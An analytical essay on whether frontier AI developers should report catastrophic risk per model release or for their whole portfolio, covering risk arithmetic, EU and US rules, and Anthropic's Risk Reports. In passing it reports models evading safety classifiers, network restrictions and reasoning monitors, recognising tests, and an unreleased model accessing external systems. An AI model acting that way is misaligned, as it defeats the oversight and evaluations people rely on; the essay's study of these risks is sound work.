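# Per-model and portfolio risk in frontier AI developers' catastrophic risk reports

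## What a risk figure counts, and over what period

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train and run the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish assessments of the chance that their systems will contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by sabotaging the organisation that relies on them. Much of this reporting comes out with each new model, in a system card that describes the model's capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also publishes a broader report every few months. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, assesses the company's activities as a whole, including models used only internally.

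The two documents differ because a developer runs many systems at once. Besides its newest release, it may have older versions that customers still use, variants for particular clients, and models that only its staff can use. People disagree about whether catastrophic risk reports should give one assessment per release, one judgement for the whole company, or a numeric total.

If a developer has ten systems in use, and each has a 0.1% chance a year of contributing to a catastrophe, the developer could publish ten reports that each correctly give a risk of 0.1% a year. But if the systems are independent and all stay in use, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1.0% a year and about 4.9% over five years.

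The arithmetic starts from the chance that nothing goes wrong. A system with probability p of contributing to a catastrophe in a given year has probability 1 − p of getting through that year without one. For n independent systems those chances multiply to (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is the remainder:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of n systems independently has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one does so that year is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.1% and n = 10, the chance is 0.996%. When p is small, the result is close to n × p, so adding 0.1% ten times gives almost the same answer. Ten systems running for five years make fifty system-years, which raises the chance to 1 − 0.999^50, or 4.88%. If half of the systems retire after the first year, there are only thirty system-years and the chance falls to about 3.0%. The formula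 can mislead when systems share a weakness, as models with common training or safeguards may.

### What there is to count

The n in the formula is less obvious than it looks. A developer could count any of the following.

- A model is one trained set of weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Claude Opus 4.6 is a model.
- A version is a numbered or dated update of a model. Old and new versions can run side by side for as long as the developer keeps the old one available.
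- A fine-tune is a model that has had further training for a narrower purpose. Variants of this general kind can need their own analysis: in February Anthropic gave separate alignment assessments to a form of Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals and to Claude Gov, which derives from Claude Sonnet 4.5.
- A safeguard configuration is a model together with the filters, monitoring and access rules around it. Anthropic (2026), in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, describes the two as configurations of a single new model. A count of models gives one here, and a count of configurations gives two.
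- An internal deployment is the use of a model inside the developer, for example for coding or research, whether or not the public ever gets it. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, reported on an internal Anthropic model that appeared to be more powerful than the company's top Mythos model. A count of releases would miss it.

A developer's portfolio is all the models, versions, fine-tunes and internal systems it runs or makes available at a given time. The portfolio total is the combined risk from everything in the portfolio over a stated period.

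*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) uses a somewhat wider unit, the "AI macrosystem". This includes every running copy of a model (millions of instances of OpenAI's GPT-4, in the paper's example), along with the non-AI software and the people that keep the models working safely, such as contractors who review flagged outputs. Because the macrosystem is too large to analyse in one piece, the paper proposes dividing it into subsystems, such as an agent plus the classifier that monitors its outputs. The developer then assesses what each subsystem could do alone, and afterwards what several could do through interactions that separate per-model figures can easily leave out.

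How strict a limit is also depends on the unit it applies to. A ceiling of 0.1% a year on each system allows a developer with ten independent systems a total risk of about 1.0% a year, and a developer with thirty about 3.0%. A developer could even meet the ceiling by splitting one product into two. US rules on rocket launches offer a comparison, though they divided risk by hazard rather than by system. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recounts that the rules once set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure, then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. The total allowance barely changed, from 90 to 100 in a million. But a launch with a risk of 60 in a million from debris alone, which would have failed before, can now pass if the other two hazards are small enough.

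A risk figure also needs a defined event. Clymer and colleagues say a catastrophe might mean billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Anthropic uses the term for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Adding a 0.1% chance of the lesser event to a 0.1% chance of the greater one does not give a useful total.

A risk figure also needs a definition of "contributing" to a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* counts a catastrophe as caused by an AI macrosystem if it would have been unlikely without the direct involvement of the macrosystem's AI systems. Anthropic's February analysis of sabotage instead covers model actions that greatly raise the likelihood of a later catastrophe (for example, a proportional increase of 50% or more). A 0.1% chance of such sabotage is therefore not a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and how much it adds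 to the risk depends on how likely the catastrophe already was.

### At least one, several, or how much harm

With the units and the event settled, "the risk" can still mean the probability of at least one catastrophe, the probability of several, or the expected harm, which is each possible harm multiplied by its probability and then summed. For ten independent systems at 0.1% a year each, with a supposed 1,000 deaths per catastrophe, the values are:

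| | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|
| At least one catastrophe | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| Two or more catastrophes | 0.0045% | 0.12% |
| Expected deaths | 10 | 50 |

Someone who wants to know how likely the world is to get through the period unharmed needs the top row. Someone planning emergency services might care about the middle row, because a second disaster could arrive before the response to the first is over. A comparison of costs and benefits needs expected harm, which can change greatly while the probabilities stay the same. If a catastrophe from one of the ten systems would kill a million people instead of 1,000, the first two rows would not change, but expected deaths would rise from 10 to 1,009 a year.

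Reports can mix these quantities within a few pages. In its chapter on misalignment (roughly, a model acting on goals its developer did not intend), Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August claims that expected harm from known misalignment is low, that severe, pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely, and that catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The first claim concerns an amount of harm, the second the probability of a condition that might lead to harm, and the third what would happen if that condition held. Each is sensible to estimate, but combining them into an answer for the whole portfolio takes further steps, and verbal ratings don't provide a rule for those steps.

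### The period

Risks of 0.1% per release, 0.1% a year and 0.1% over a model's lifetime are different, and they have to be converted to a common period before anyone can add them. Suppose a report gives a risk of 0.1% for a release without stating the period it covers. If the figure covers two years of service, the risk is about 0.05% a year. If it covers only the first three months, and the danger continues at the same rate, the risk is about 0.4% a year, which is eight times as high.

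Older industries chose periods that fit their exposure. Koessler and colleagues cite a US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, while nuclear limits are set per reactor-year or plant-year. Converting an hourly limit to a yearly one requires knowing the hours of use. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year exactly at the aviation limit has a three-in-a-million chance of such a failure each year. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest a possible period of 12 months, which would suit the yearly business cycle. They also point out that developing a biological weapon may take several years, so a 12-month figure would exclude such a case.

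*Safety Cases* instead sets the period by a "deployment window" in which the macrosystem operates. The developer argues that the probability of a catastrophe during the window is below an acceptable threshold (the paper's example is 0.1%), and a longer window requires a new assessment. This is workable, but a threshold per window is hard to interpret without knowing the window's length. A developer that approves four consecutive three-month windows, at 0.1% each, has accepted a risk of about 0.4% for the year.

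The deployment window is also different from the 12 months, since it is the period in which systems run, while the 12 months are the period in which harm must appear. If someone obtains a weapon design from a model this year and uses the weapon three years later, the exposure occurs this year but the harm does not. A report that gives "a yearly risk" has to specify whether it counts harm by the year of exposure or the year the harm occurs, or long-delayed harms may be left out of every year's figure.

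Even a properly stated yearly rate can become outdated. A developer may test a model at release and find that it can't do some dangerous task, but users may later build better software around it that lets it do so. Clymer and colleagues expect that a developer's testers will not find the best such software for every task, so the developer must argue that later advances will be small or that it can track them and reassess.

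The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, ties each Risk Report to a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. That date helps settle which systems the risk judgement covers, but doesn't by itself settle how far into the future the judgement applies. A reader might assume it applies until the next report, due in three to six months, or might just as reasonably assume it includes whatever today's models eventually lead to.

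### Increments and marginal risk

An increment is the change that one release, modification or retirement makes to the portfolio total. It can differ from the new model's own risk. For example, if a model with a yearly risk of 0.1% replaces an older one with 0.2%, the increment is roughly −0.1 percentage points. A developer that judges releases only by their increments could approve ten in a row at 0.1 points each without ever asking whether the combined increase of 1.0 points is acceptable.

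A developer's marginal risk is the amount its systems add to overall risk, given that other developers' systems are also available. Suppose the chance of an AI-assisted biological attack is 3.0% a year, and would still be 2.8% if one developer shut down all its systems, because most attackers would turn to a rival's model. That developer's marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points, even if the chance that its own systems play a part in an attack is 1.0%. Anthropic reports marginal risk and also "absolute" risk, by which the February report means the level that the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Neither figure is the total risk from Anthropic's own portfolio. Koessler and colleagues add that the baseline for marginal risk is unsettled, since it might or might not include the company's own existing systems. If it does, the "marginal" figure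 for a new model is closer to an increment, which compares the developer's portfolio with what it was the day before.

### Three positions, and the words they argue over

Supporters of per-release reporting want one assessment for each new model with its safeguards. The developer has a decision to make at release, and the test results available then are for that model.

A second approach is to make one periodic judgement of the risk from all of a developer's systems and practices, without adding up separate risk figures. Anthropic's policy follows this approach, as it calls for an overall risk assessment in every Risk Report and does not tie the reports to releases.

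Advocates of a numeric total want the probability of catastrophe from the entire portfolio over a stated period, and a limit to compare it with. *Safety Cases* sketches an optional step that might produce such a figure, assigning a probability to each claim in the safety argument and combining these into an overall estimate.

A developer can follow more than one of these approaches at once. In February 2026 Anthropic published both its first company-wide Risk Report and a report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 alone. The disagreement is over which document should carry the main conclusion. The answer depends on whether figures for single reactors gave a fair picture of nuclear sites that had several, whether anyone can meaningfully add the risks of several AI systems, and which systems should be counted.

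At least at Anthropic, published ratings are mostly words such as "low", so the dispute is also about what those words cover. Anthropic (2026) introduced Risk Reports on its policy page as documents that "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the headline ratings in the February report are verbal. The pilot report by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), which covered Anthropic's deployed models as of summer 2025, also gave its conclusion in words. Koessler and colleagues observe that very few regulators appear to use verbal thresholds. A middle course is to assign each word a range of probabilities.

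Without such a range, it is hard to tell what a rating commits the developer to. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research and summarised its claim as very low catastrophic risk from "Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model". This could mean that the risk is very low for each model on its own, or for all of them together. If "very low" meant anything up to 0.1% a year, ten independent systems could each be rated very low and still have a combined risk of 1.0% a year, ten times the limit for that rating.

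Release documents can have the same ambiguity. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low" and refers to the August Risk Report for the change. The stated reason is greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. This is a reason to be less sure of Anthropic's models in general, so it doesn't show how much risk the two new models added.

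## Reporting risk for each model release

A developer has the most control over a model's risk just before release, when it can still hold the model back, limit who gets access, or add safeguards. These options narrow after release and mostly disappear if anyone can download the weights. The basic argument for per-release reporting is that a risk assessment helps most while the developer still has a decision to make, and the decision at release concerns one model.

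The evidence is also specific to particular models, because testers measure what one set of weights can do and how well one set of filters works. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case, a document long used in safety-critical industries, as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Such an argument is hard to write for everything a company runs because the contexts differ so much. A public chatbot behind filters and a coding agent with access to the company's own servers can fail in different ways, and evidence about one may be of little use in assessing the other.

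Per-model reports make it easier to trace responsibility. If a model contributes to a disaster, investigators can start with its report when finding out who approved it and on what evidence. With only a company-wide judgement, they would first have to work out which part of it was wrong.

Supporters can also argue that the most capable model accounts for most of the risk. Suppose the newest model has a yearly risk of 0.1%, and each older model has a tenth of the risk of its successor. Any number of older models would then bring the total to at most about 0.11%, so a report on the newest model would leave out very little. But if ten models each have a yearly risk near 0.1%, the same report would leave out about nine-tenths of the total. The argument therefore depends on how much a developer's models differ in capability, and on whether the older ones have weaker safeguards.

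### The EU's Model Reports

The EU has detailed rules for reporting risk model by model. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice from July 2025, gives developers of the most advanced general-purpose models a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign up agree to send the EU's AI Office a Model Report before they place a model on the market.

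In the Model Report, the developer has to justify why the model's risks are acceptable, give details of its safety margins, and list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would stop holding. It also has to provide:

- its risk estimates, in words or numbers;
- a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when testers draw out the model's full capabilities;
- all evaluation results that bear on the risk, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
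- an account of how it decided to go ahead.

If the risks are not acceptable, the developer may not proceed. The AI Office can give a developer acting in good faith up to 15 extra business days to deliver the full report, but the developer must send an interim version with the justification without delay.

For risk assessment, "model" generally covers all the versions that together account for the model's risk, including the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. A developer therefore can't assess only its best-behaved version. In rules that compare models with each other, however, "model" means a single version.

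One Model Report may cover several models if the risk assessment and safeguards for one can't be understood without reference to the others. A large model and a smaller one that relies on the same monitoring might qualify. This condition doesn't require the developer to combine the models' risks. Developers must also judge whether the "overall systemic risk" is acceptable. In context, this seems to mean the different risks from one model taken together, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, rather than the total risk from all of a developer's models.

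After release, a developer must update the report if there are reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined the justification. That could be further training, access to new tools, a change in how people use the model, or a serious incident involving this model or a similar one. If the developer deliberately changes a model, it must finish the update before offering the changed version on the market. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, the developer will release a more capable one in less than a month, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer".

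That last category lets developers do less work on models that resemble one they have already assessed. To use it for a given risk, a developer compares the new model with a "safe reference model". The new model must not create any materially different route to harm that the developer can reasonably foresee. It must score no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks of general and risk-specific capability, although the developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. There must also be no other known reason to think the risk has materially increased.

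A model that qualifies needs no independent external evaluation for the risk in question, and the developer doesn't have to publish a summary of its Model Report. These exemptions save a lot of work for a developer that releases models often. But they depend on the reference model, which can lose its status, for example if an incident casts doubt on its safety. The developer then has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped.

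Several parts of the European rules already cover more than a single release. Each developer must maintain a framework that takes into account all the models it is developing, selling or using, and reassess it at least every 12 months. Each Model Report must describe how the model helps to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The rules also list interactions with other AI systems as a possible source of risk. But a developer could do all of this without estimating the combined risk of its models.

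### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk from that model, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. The act defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties, so a model that stays inside the company doesn't require a report.

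The act has a separate reporting rule for internal use. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and report to the office. One summary can cover all of a developer's internal models, so this rule is closer to portfolio reporting. But developers send these summaries to the state rather than publishing them like their reports on released models, and the act doesn't require anyone to combine the two.

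SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single model. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of "a frontier model" will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of several things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. In California's codes, the singular generally includes the plural, so an attack involving two models would probably still count.

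The single-incident condition is harder to get around. If a developer's models contributed to six separate attacks in a year that each killed ten people, no incident would meet the threshold, even though 60 people had died. A developer can comply with SB 53 without ever assessing the combined harm from separate incidents.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 had a stricter rule for individual models, which would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that moved it closer to California's approach. The amended act requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

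Anthropic's proposal for US federal rules, the *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), would require both kinds of document. Large developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, covering all their externally available models and any substantially riskier models they use internally. They would also publish a system card when they deploy a model for general access that is materially more capable than any they have deployed before, or that has materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of comparable or greater capability. The safeguards condition matters because a model can be less capable than its predecessor but more dangerous if weaker safeguards let users access more of its capabilities.

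### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind do

Developers have long tested models at times other than release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an older comparison of company policies, found that the policies typically call for evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment. These evaluations still assessed individual models.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets capability thresholds called High and Critical for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

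eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. A risk report published only at release would have come too late for that incident. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same month, OpenAI acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

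OpenAI has nevertheless kept classifying one model at a time. *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, names Astra as the first model OpenAI has designated Critical for cybersecurity, which triggers stronger safeguard requirements. The *GPT-6.2 System Card*, from November 2026, covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and has a section on their internal deployment. According to the card, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biological and chemical risks, but only Astra meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement. A single rating for the pair would have hidden this difference, which supports assessing each model separately.

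OpenAI has also started to move the decision to before release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally amounting to a safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions). OpenAI treats a safety case as a goal, and concedes that it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The unit of assessment is a training run, which might lead to several products or none.

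OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safeguards in three stages. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. During internal deployment, it tests their alignment and closely monitors their behaviour. For external deployment, it adds protections against misuse and misalignment at scale. These stages cover much more of a model's life than a release report would, but they still mostly follow one model at a time, so two models could each pass all three without anyone assessing what they might do together.

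Outside evaluators are also starting to work across these stages. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will run two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and that the evaluator Apollo Research will get access to selected OpenAI models, including some unreleased ones.

OpenAI has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its legal duties in California and the EU. Under this framework, risk assessment may take place throughout a model's life and may draw on what the company has learned from other deployed models. Those lessons make the new model's risk estimate better informed, but the estimate doesn't include the risk from the other models. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach, including for internal practices that go beyond what the law requires.

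Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "Critical Capability Levels" as those at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions. Under the third version, from September 2025, the company reviews a safety case before externally launching a model that has reached one of these levels. For capabilities in machine learning research, that version extends the reviews to large-scale internal deployments. The release date is a poor trigger for reviewing these capabilities because a model that dramatically speeds up AI research could be dangerous even if no customer ever uses it.

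### Comparing a new model with an older one

If a developer has already accepted the risk of one model, it can argue that a new model is no riskier. This comparison is often the best evidence available, because running two models through the same tests is much easier than estimating the chance that either will cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July, relies heavily on such comparisons.

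Anthropic had rated the alignment risk of Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model at the time, as very low. It found that Opus 5 was not more capable than Fable 5 overall, showed no new worrying alignment properties, and was not better at covert action in a way that would lower confidence in the assessment. It therefore rated the alignment risk with Opus 5 as very low too.

For biological weapons, Anthropic compared Opus 5 with Claude Mythos 5, and the results were more mixed. Opus 5 scored 0.59 on a virology test that includes images, compared with 0.56 for Mythos 5 and an average of about 0.22 for human experts. Opus 5 also matched or beat Mythos 5 at predicting whether modified virus shells would assemble correctly. It had a higher median score on an RNA sequence design task, but when the models could learn from graded earlier attempts at that task, it did slightly worse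 than Mythos 5 on nearly every measure.

Anthropic still judged Mythos 5 to be the stronger model for dangerous biological work, mainly because Opus 5 tends to get too absorbed in checking its own results. In one example from the card, a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan the design of 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical related protein. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, while an early version of Opus 5 failed in both of its attempts, one of which produced 17 unranked designs after the model gave up on part of the goal.

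This is relevant evidence, since a real weapons programme would look more like a long project than a short test. But one run against two, with an early version of the new model, is a small sample. Anthropic also used the comparison to decide how much to test Opus 5. It concluded that Opus 5 did not push the frontier beyond Mythos 5, so it did not hold sessions in which experts try to draw out dangerous help, or trials that measure how much the model helps human participants. If that conclusion was wrong, Anthropic left out some of the tests most likely to reveal the error. However, these tests are expensive, and running them on every model would leave less time for the models that do push the frontier.

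Comparisons can also mislead when the tests get worse. OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. thezvi argues that evaluations become more misleading over time and the challenge also grows, so similar scores mean developers are losing ground. That seems right at least where a model knows it is being tested, because a good score is then weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

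Even if Anthropic's comparison was correct and Opus 5 was no riskier than the older model, the risk it added would depend on what happened to that model. If the older model had a risk of 0.1% a year, Opus 5 would have at most the same. If users moved to Opus 5 and Anthropic retired the older model, the total would stay the same or fall. If both stayed in service and Opus 5 attracted new users, the total could rise to about 0.2%, assuming the risks were independent.

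Anthropic does not believe that Opus 5 raises the risk from misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings beyond the level in its earlier assessment for Claude Mythos Preview. Fully supporting that conclusion would require knowing how much people use each model as well as how each behaves. Anthropic's internal monitoring found that Opus 5 occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or more rarely to access a service illegitimately. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (individual model responses), a rate comparable to that of Mythos 5. But even if two models have the same rate, the number of attempts across the company can keep growing as use increases. At a rate of exactly 0.01%, a million completions would contain 100 attempts and ten million would contain 1,000.

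The comparison is even less informative about total risk. Its result would be the same whether Anthropic had two models in service or twenty, and even if the older model's risk had been too high all along. Anthropic makes the overall judgement in its company-wide Risk Reports and uses the system card to explain whether a new model changes the latest judgement. The uncertainty that had led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating by September seems to apply to older models as well, so the "very low" rating that Opus 5 had partly inherited in July no longer looked secure.

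The comparison is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the most capable model carries most of the risk. That idea is most plausible when the newest model is far more capable than the others. Developers tend to argue that a new model is "no more capable" than an existing one when the two are close, which is when adding a second model could increase total risk the most.

### Many small steps

The main objection to per-release reporting is that many small increases in risk can each pass and still add up to a large one. Suppose a developer treats any rise in risk of 5% or less as immaterial, and compares each model only with the one before it. If each of 15 releases raised risk by 5%, all of them would pass, but the newest model would have about twice the risk of the original (1.05^15 ≈ 2.08).

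Taken alone, the system card rule in Anthropic's federal proposal could miss gradual increases in capability. A developer would need a system card only for a model that was materially more capable than any it had deployed before, or had materially weaker safeguards than a comparable one. If every model were slightly better than the last, none might ever need a system card, even after the small improvements had added up to a large change. The proposal would then rely on its six-monthly company-wide risk report, which would probably cover the change.

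One remedy is to measure change from a fixed point. In its first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a full assessment when a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model, or when it had accumulated six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements. If each release had 1.5 times the effective compute of its predecessor, the fourth release after a full assessment would reach about 5.1 times and trigger a new one. Under this kind of rule, a developer can't avoid a full assessment by releasing models in small steps, though it might still miss a danger that comes from better tools rather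 than more training.

The European Commission's rules for similar models include a partial version of the same idea. A safe reference model must have completed the full risk assessment, unless it was on the market before the code's publication in July 2025. A model that had only a reduced assessment therefore does not seem to qualify as the reference for the next one, which should stop developers from building a long chain of comparisons.

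Regular reassessment helps detect changes in risk between releases. If users find better ways to draw out a model's capabilities, a review every six months should catch this even if the developer hasn't changed the model. However, the European requirement covers only a developer's most capable models, and its exemption for similar models excludes some of those. An older model with weak safeguards could go a long time without a scheduled review, although the developer would still have to update its report if it learned of a serious problem.

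Developers can also assess similar models as a group. This saves effort and makes it easier to notice shared weaknesses, such as a filter that fails in the same way for every model. But it answers the objection only if the developer also assesses the group's combined risk. OpenAI's card for the two GPT-6.2 models compares each one with the thresholds, which shows how capable each model is but not how much risk the pair adds.

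These remedies deal well with models that gradually become more dangerous, but less well with a growing number of equally dangerous models. If a developer added the ten independent systems from the earlier example one release at a time, with none more capable than the first, a capability-based trigger would never go off. Each six-monthly review would correctly find that the model in question still had a risk of 0.1% a year, while the company's total risk rose roughly tenfold.

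Per-release reporting could fix this if each report stated the risk the new model adds and the total added since the last full assessment. The tenth report would then show a rise of about 0.9 percentage points since the first model, and the developer could decide whether to accept that rise or retire a model. But the developer would then already be keeping a portfolio total, and would need some way to estimate how much risk each model adds when its models share users, safeguards and flaws.

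## Assessing the whole company without adding up: Anthropic's Risk Reports

A developer can also assess all the models it runs together, without estimating how much risk each one adds. Anthropic did this in February 2026 in its first Risk Report, which it described as "not scoped to a single AI model". It rated four threats in words, and meant each rating to reflect all of its models and their safeguards.

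One reason to work this way is that much of the risk depends on the company rather than on any one model. Anthropic illustrated this with sabotage, in which a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with its systems or decisions. Anthropic would consider serious sabotage very unlikely if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people stayed heavily involved in reviewing it. It would consider such sabotage highly plausible if models routinely did major technical work with as little oversight as senior employees get. A company could move some way from the first situation towards the second just by trusting its existing models with more work, and no release report would record the change because nothing had been released.

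A company-wide judgement also suits a Risk Report, which has to explain why Anthropic should go on developing and deploying AI at all. A system card has the narrower purpose of helping the company decide what to do with a new model.

### From one model to the whole company

Anthropic's Risk Reports developed from its reports on single models. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It said that ruling out that its models had crossed a capability threshold for AI research was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. The report on Opus 4.6 came out on 10 February 2026. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect and introduced Risk Reports.

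Before version 3, Anthropic committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Since version 3, it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the world could end up less safe. In a Risk Report, Anthropic therefore explains whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks, rather than comparing its total risk with a fixed limit. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

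### Which models a report has to cover

Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, sets out roughly this procedure:

1. Anthropic chooses a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication.
2. It includes every model that it has publicly deployed as of that date.
3. It adds an internal model if it has determined, by the time of publication, that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those in an earlier Risk Report. Only risks from misalignment in high-stakes settings and from automated research count here. Any internal model that Anthropic is deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research qualifies automatically.
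4. For each of these models, it describes the evidence about capabilities and behaviour, and the safeguards in place.
5. It assesses each threat, gives an overall risk assessment, and explains whether the benefits justify the risks.
6. It publishes a new report every three to six months.

The policy therefore still calls for evidence on each model, although the main conclusion is about the company. To avoid repetition, Anthropic may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. It had already done something similar in its 2025 pilot, extending its analysis to Claude Opus 4.1 but not to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

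Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of an individual model in two situations. The first is when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than all of those models, in which case it has 30 days to publish the analysis.

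To decide whether an internal model belongs in a Risk Report, Anthropic compares it with models that an earlier Risk Report covered. A model left out for being too similar can't become the baseline for the next one, so small improvements should eventually add up to enough of a difference to trigger inclusion. The rule for analyses between reports is looser, because a system card also counts as a public analysis. That rule could therefore miss gradual increases, much like the system card rule in Anthropic's federal proposal. The next Risk Report would still have to cover every public model still in service.

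The test for internal models applies to one model at a time. If a report already covered one internal model, Anthropic could add nine equally risky ones, and the policy would not require it to include any of them unless they were doing large-scale autonomous research. The test also leaves out the risk from chemical and biological weapons, perhaps because Anthropic thinks its own staff are unlikely to build them.

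### The February report

In most of the February report, Anthropic analysed its most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, in detail and then discussed the others more briefly. About three of the roughly 45 pages in the sabotage chapter deal with other models. In the much shorter chapter on automated research and development (R&D), the section on other models shares a page with the overall assessment and several other headings.

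This method works if the other models are both less capable than Opus 4.6 and at least as well protected. In that case, if Opus 4.6 is safe enough, each of the others should be too. Choosing Opus 4.6 made particular sense for sabotage because Anthropic's staff used it more than any other model, so it probably had the most opportunities to cause harm inside the company.

It doesn't work when a weaker model has weaker safeguards, so Anthropic analysed two models when assessing the risk from chemical and biological weapons that already exist in some form. Opus 4.6 had what Anthropic calls ASL-3 protections, including classifiers that check conversations in real time, searches for widely available ways around the safeguards, and controls against theft of the weights. Claude Sonnet 4 had only ASL-2 protections, mainly training to avoid causing harm and a way for people to report vulnerabilities.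 Sonnet 4 had noticeably less knowledge of biology and chemistry, but it was the most capable model at the lower level of protection, and many customers used it.

The February ratings were:

| Threat | Models Anthropic focused on | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models in high-stakes settings | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated R&D in key fields | Opus 4.6 | Very low |
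| Known types of chemical or biological weapons | Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4 | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Opus 4.6 | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Choosing the most capable model at each level of protection is a sensible way to find the riskiest individual model, but it doesn't account for how many other models are nearly as risky. If Anthropic had offered five models like Sonnet 4 instead of one, the same analysis could have produced the same rating.

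Anthropic also had to draw one conclusion from four ratings. It stated in the executive summary that the risks were low for each of its priority threats, and that "with this in mind" its continued development and deployment of AI passed a cost-benefit test for society. The section headed "Overall risk assessment and risk-benefit determination" is less than a page long and follows about four pages on the benefits of having Anthropic at the frontier.

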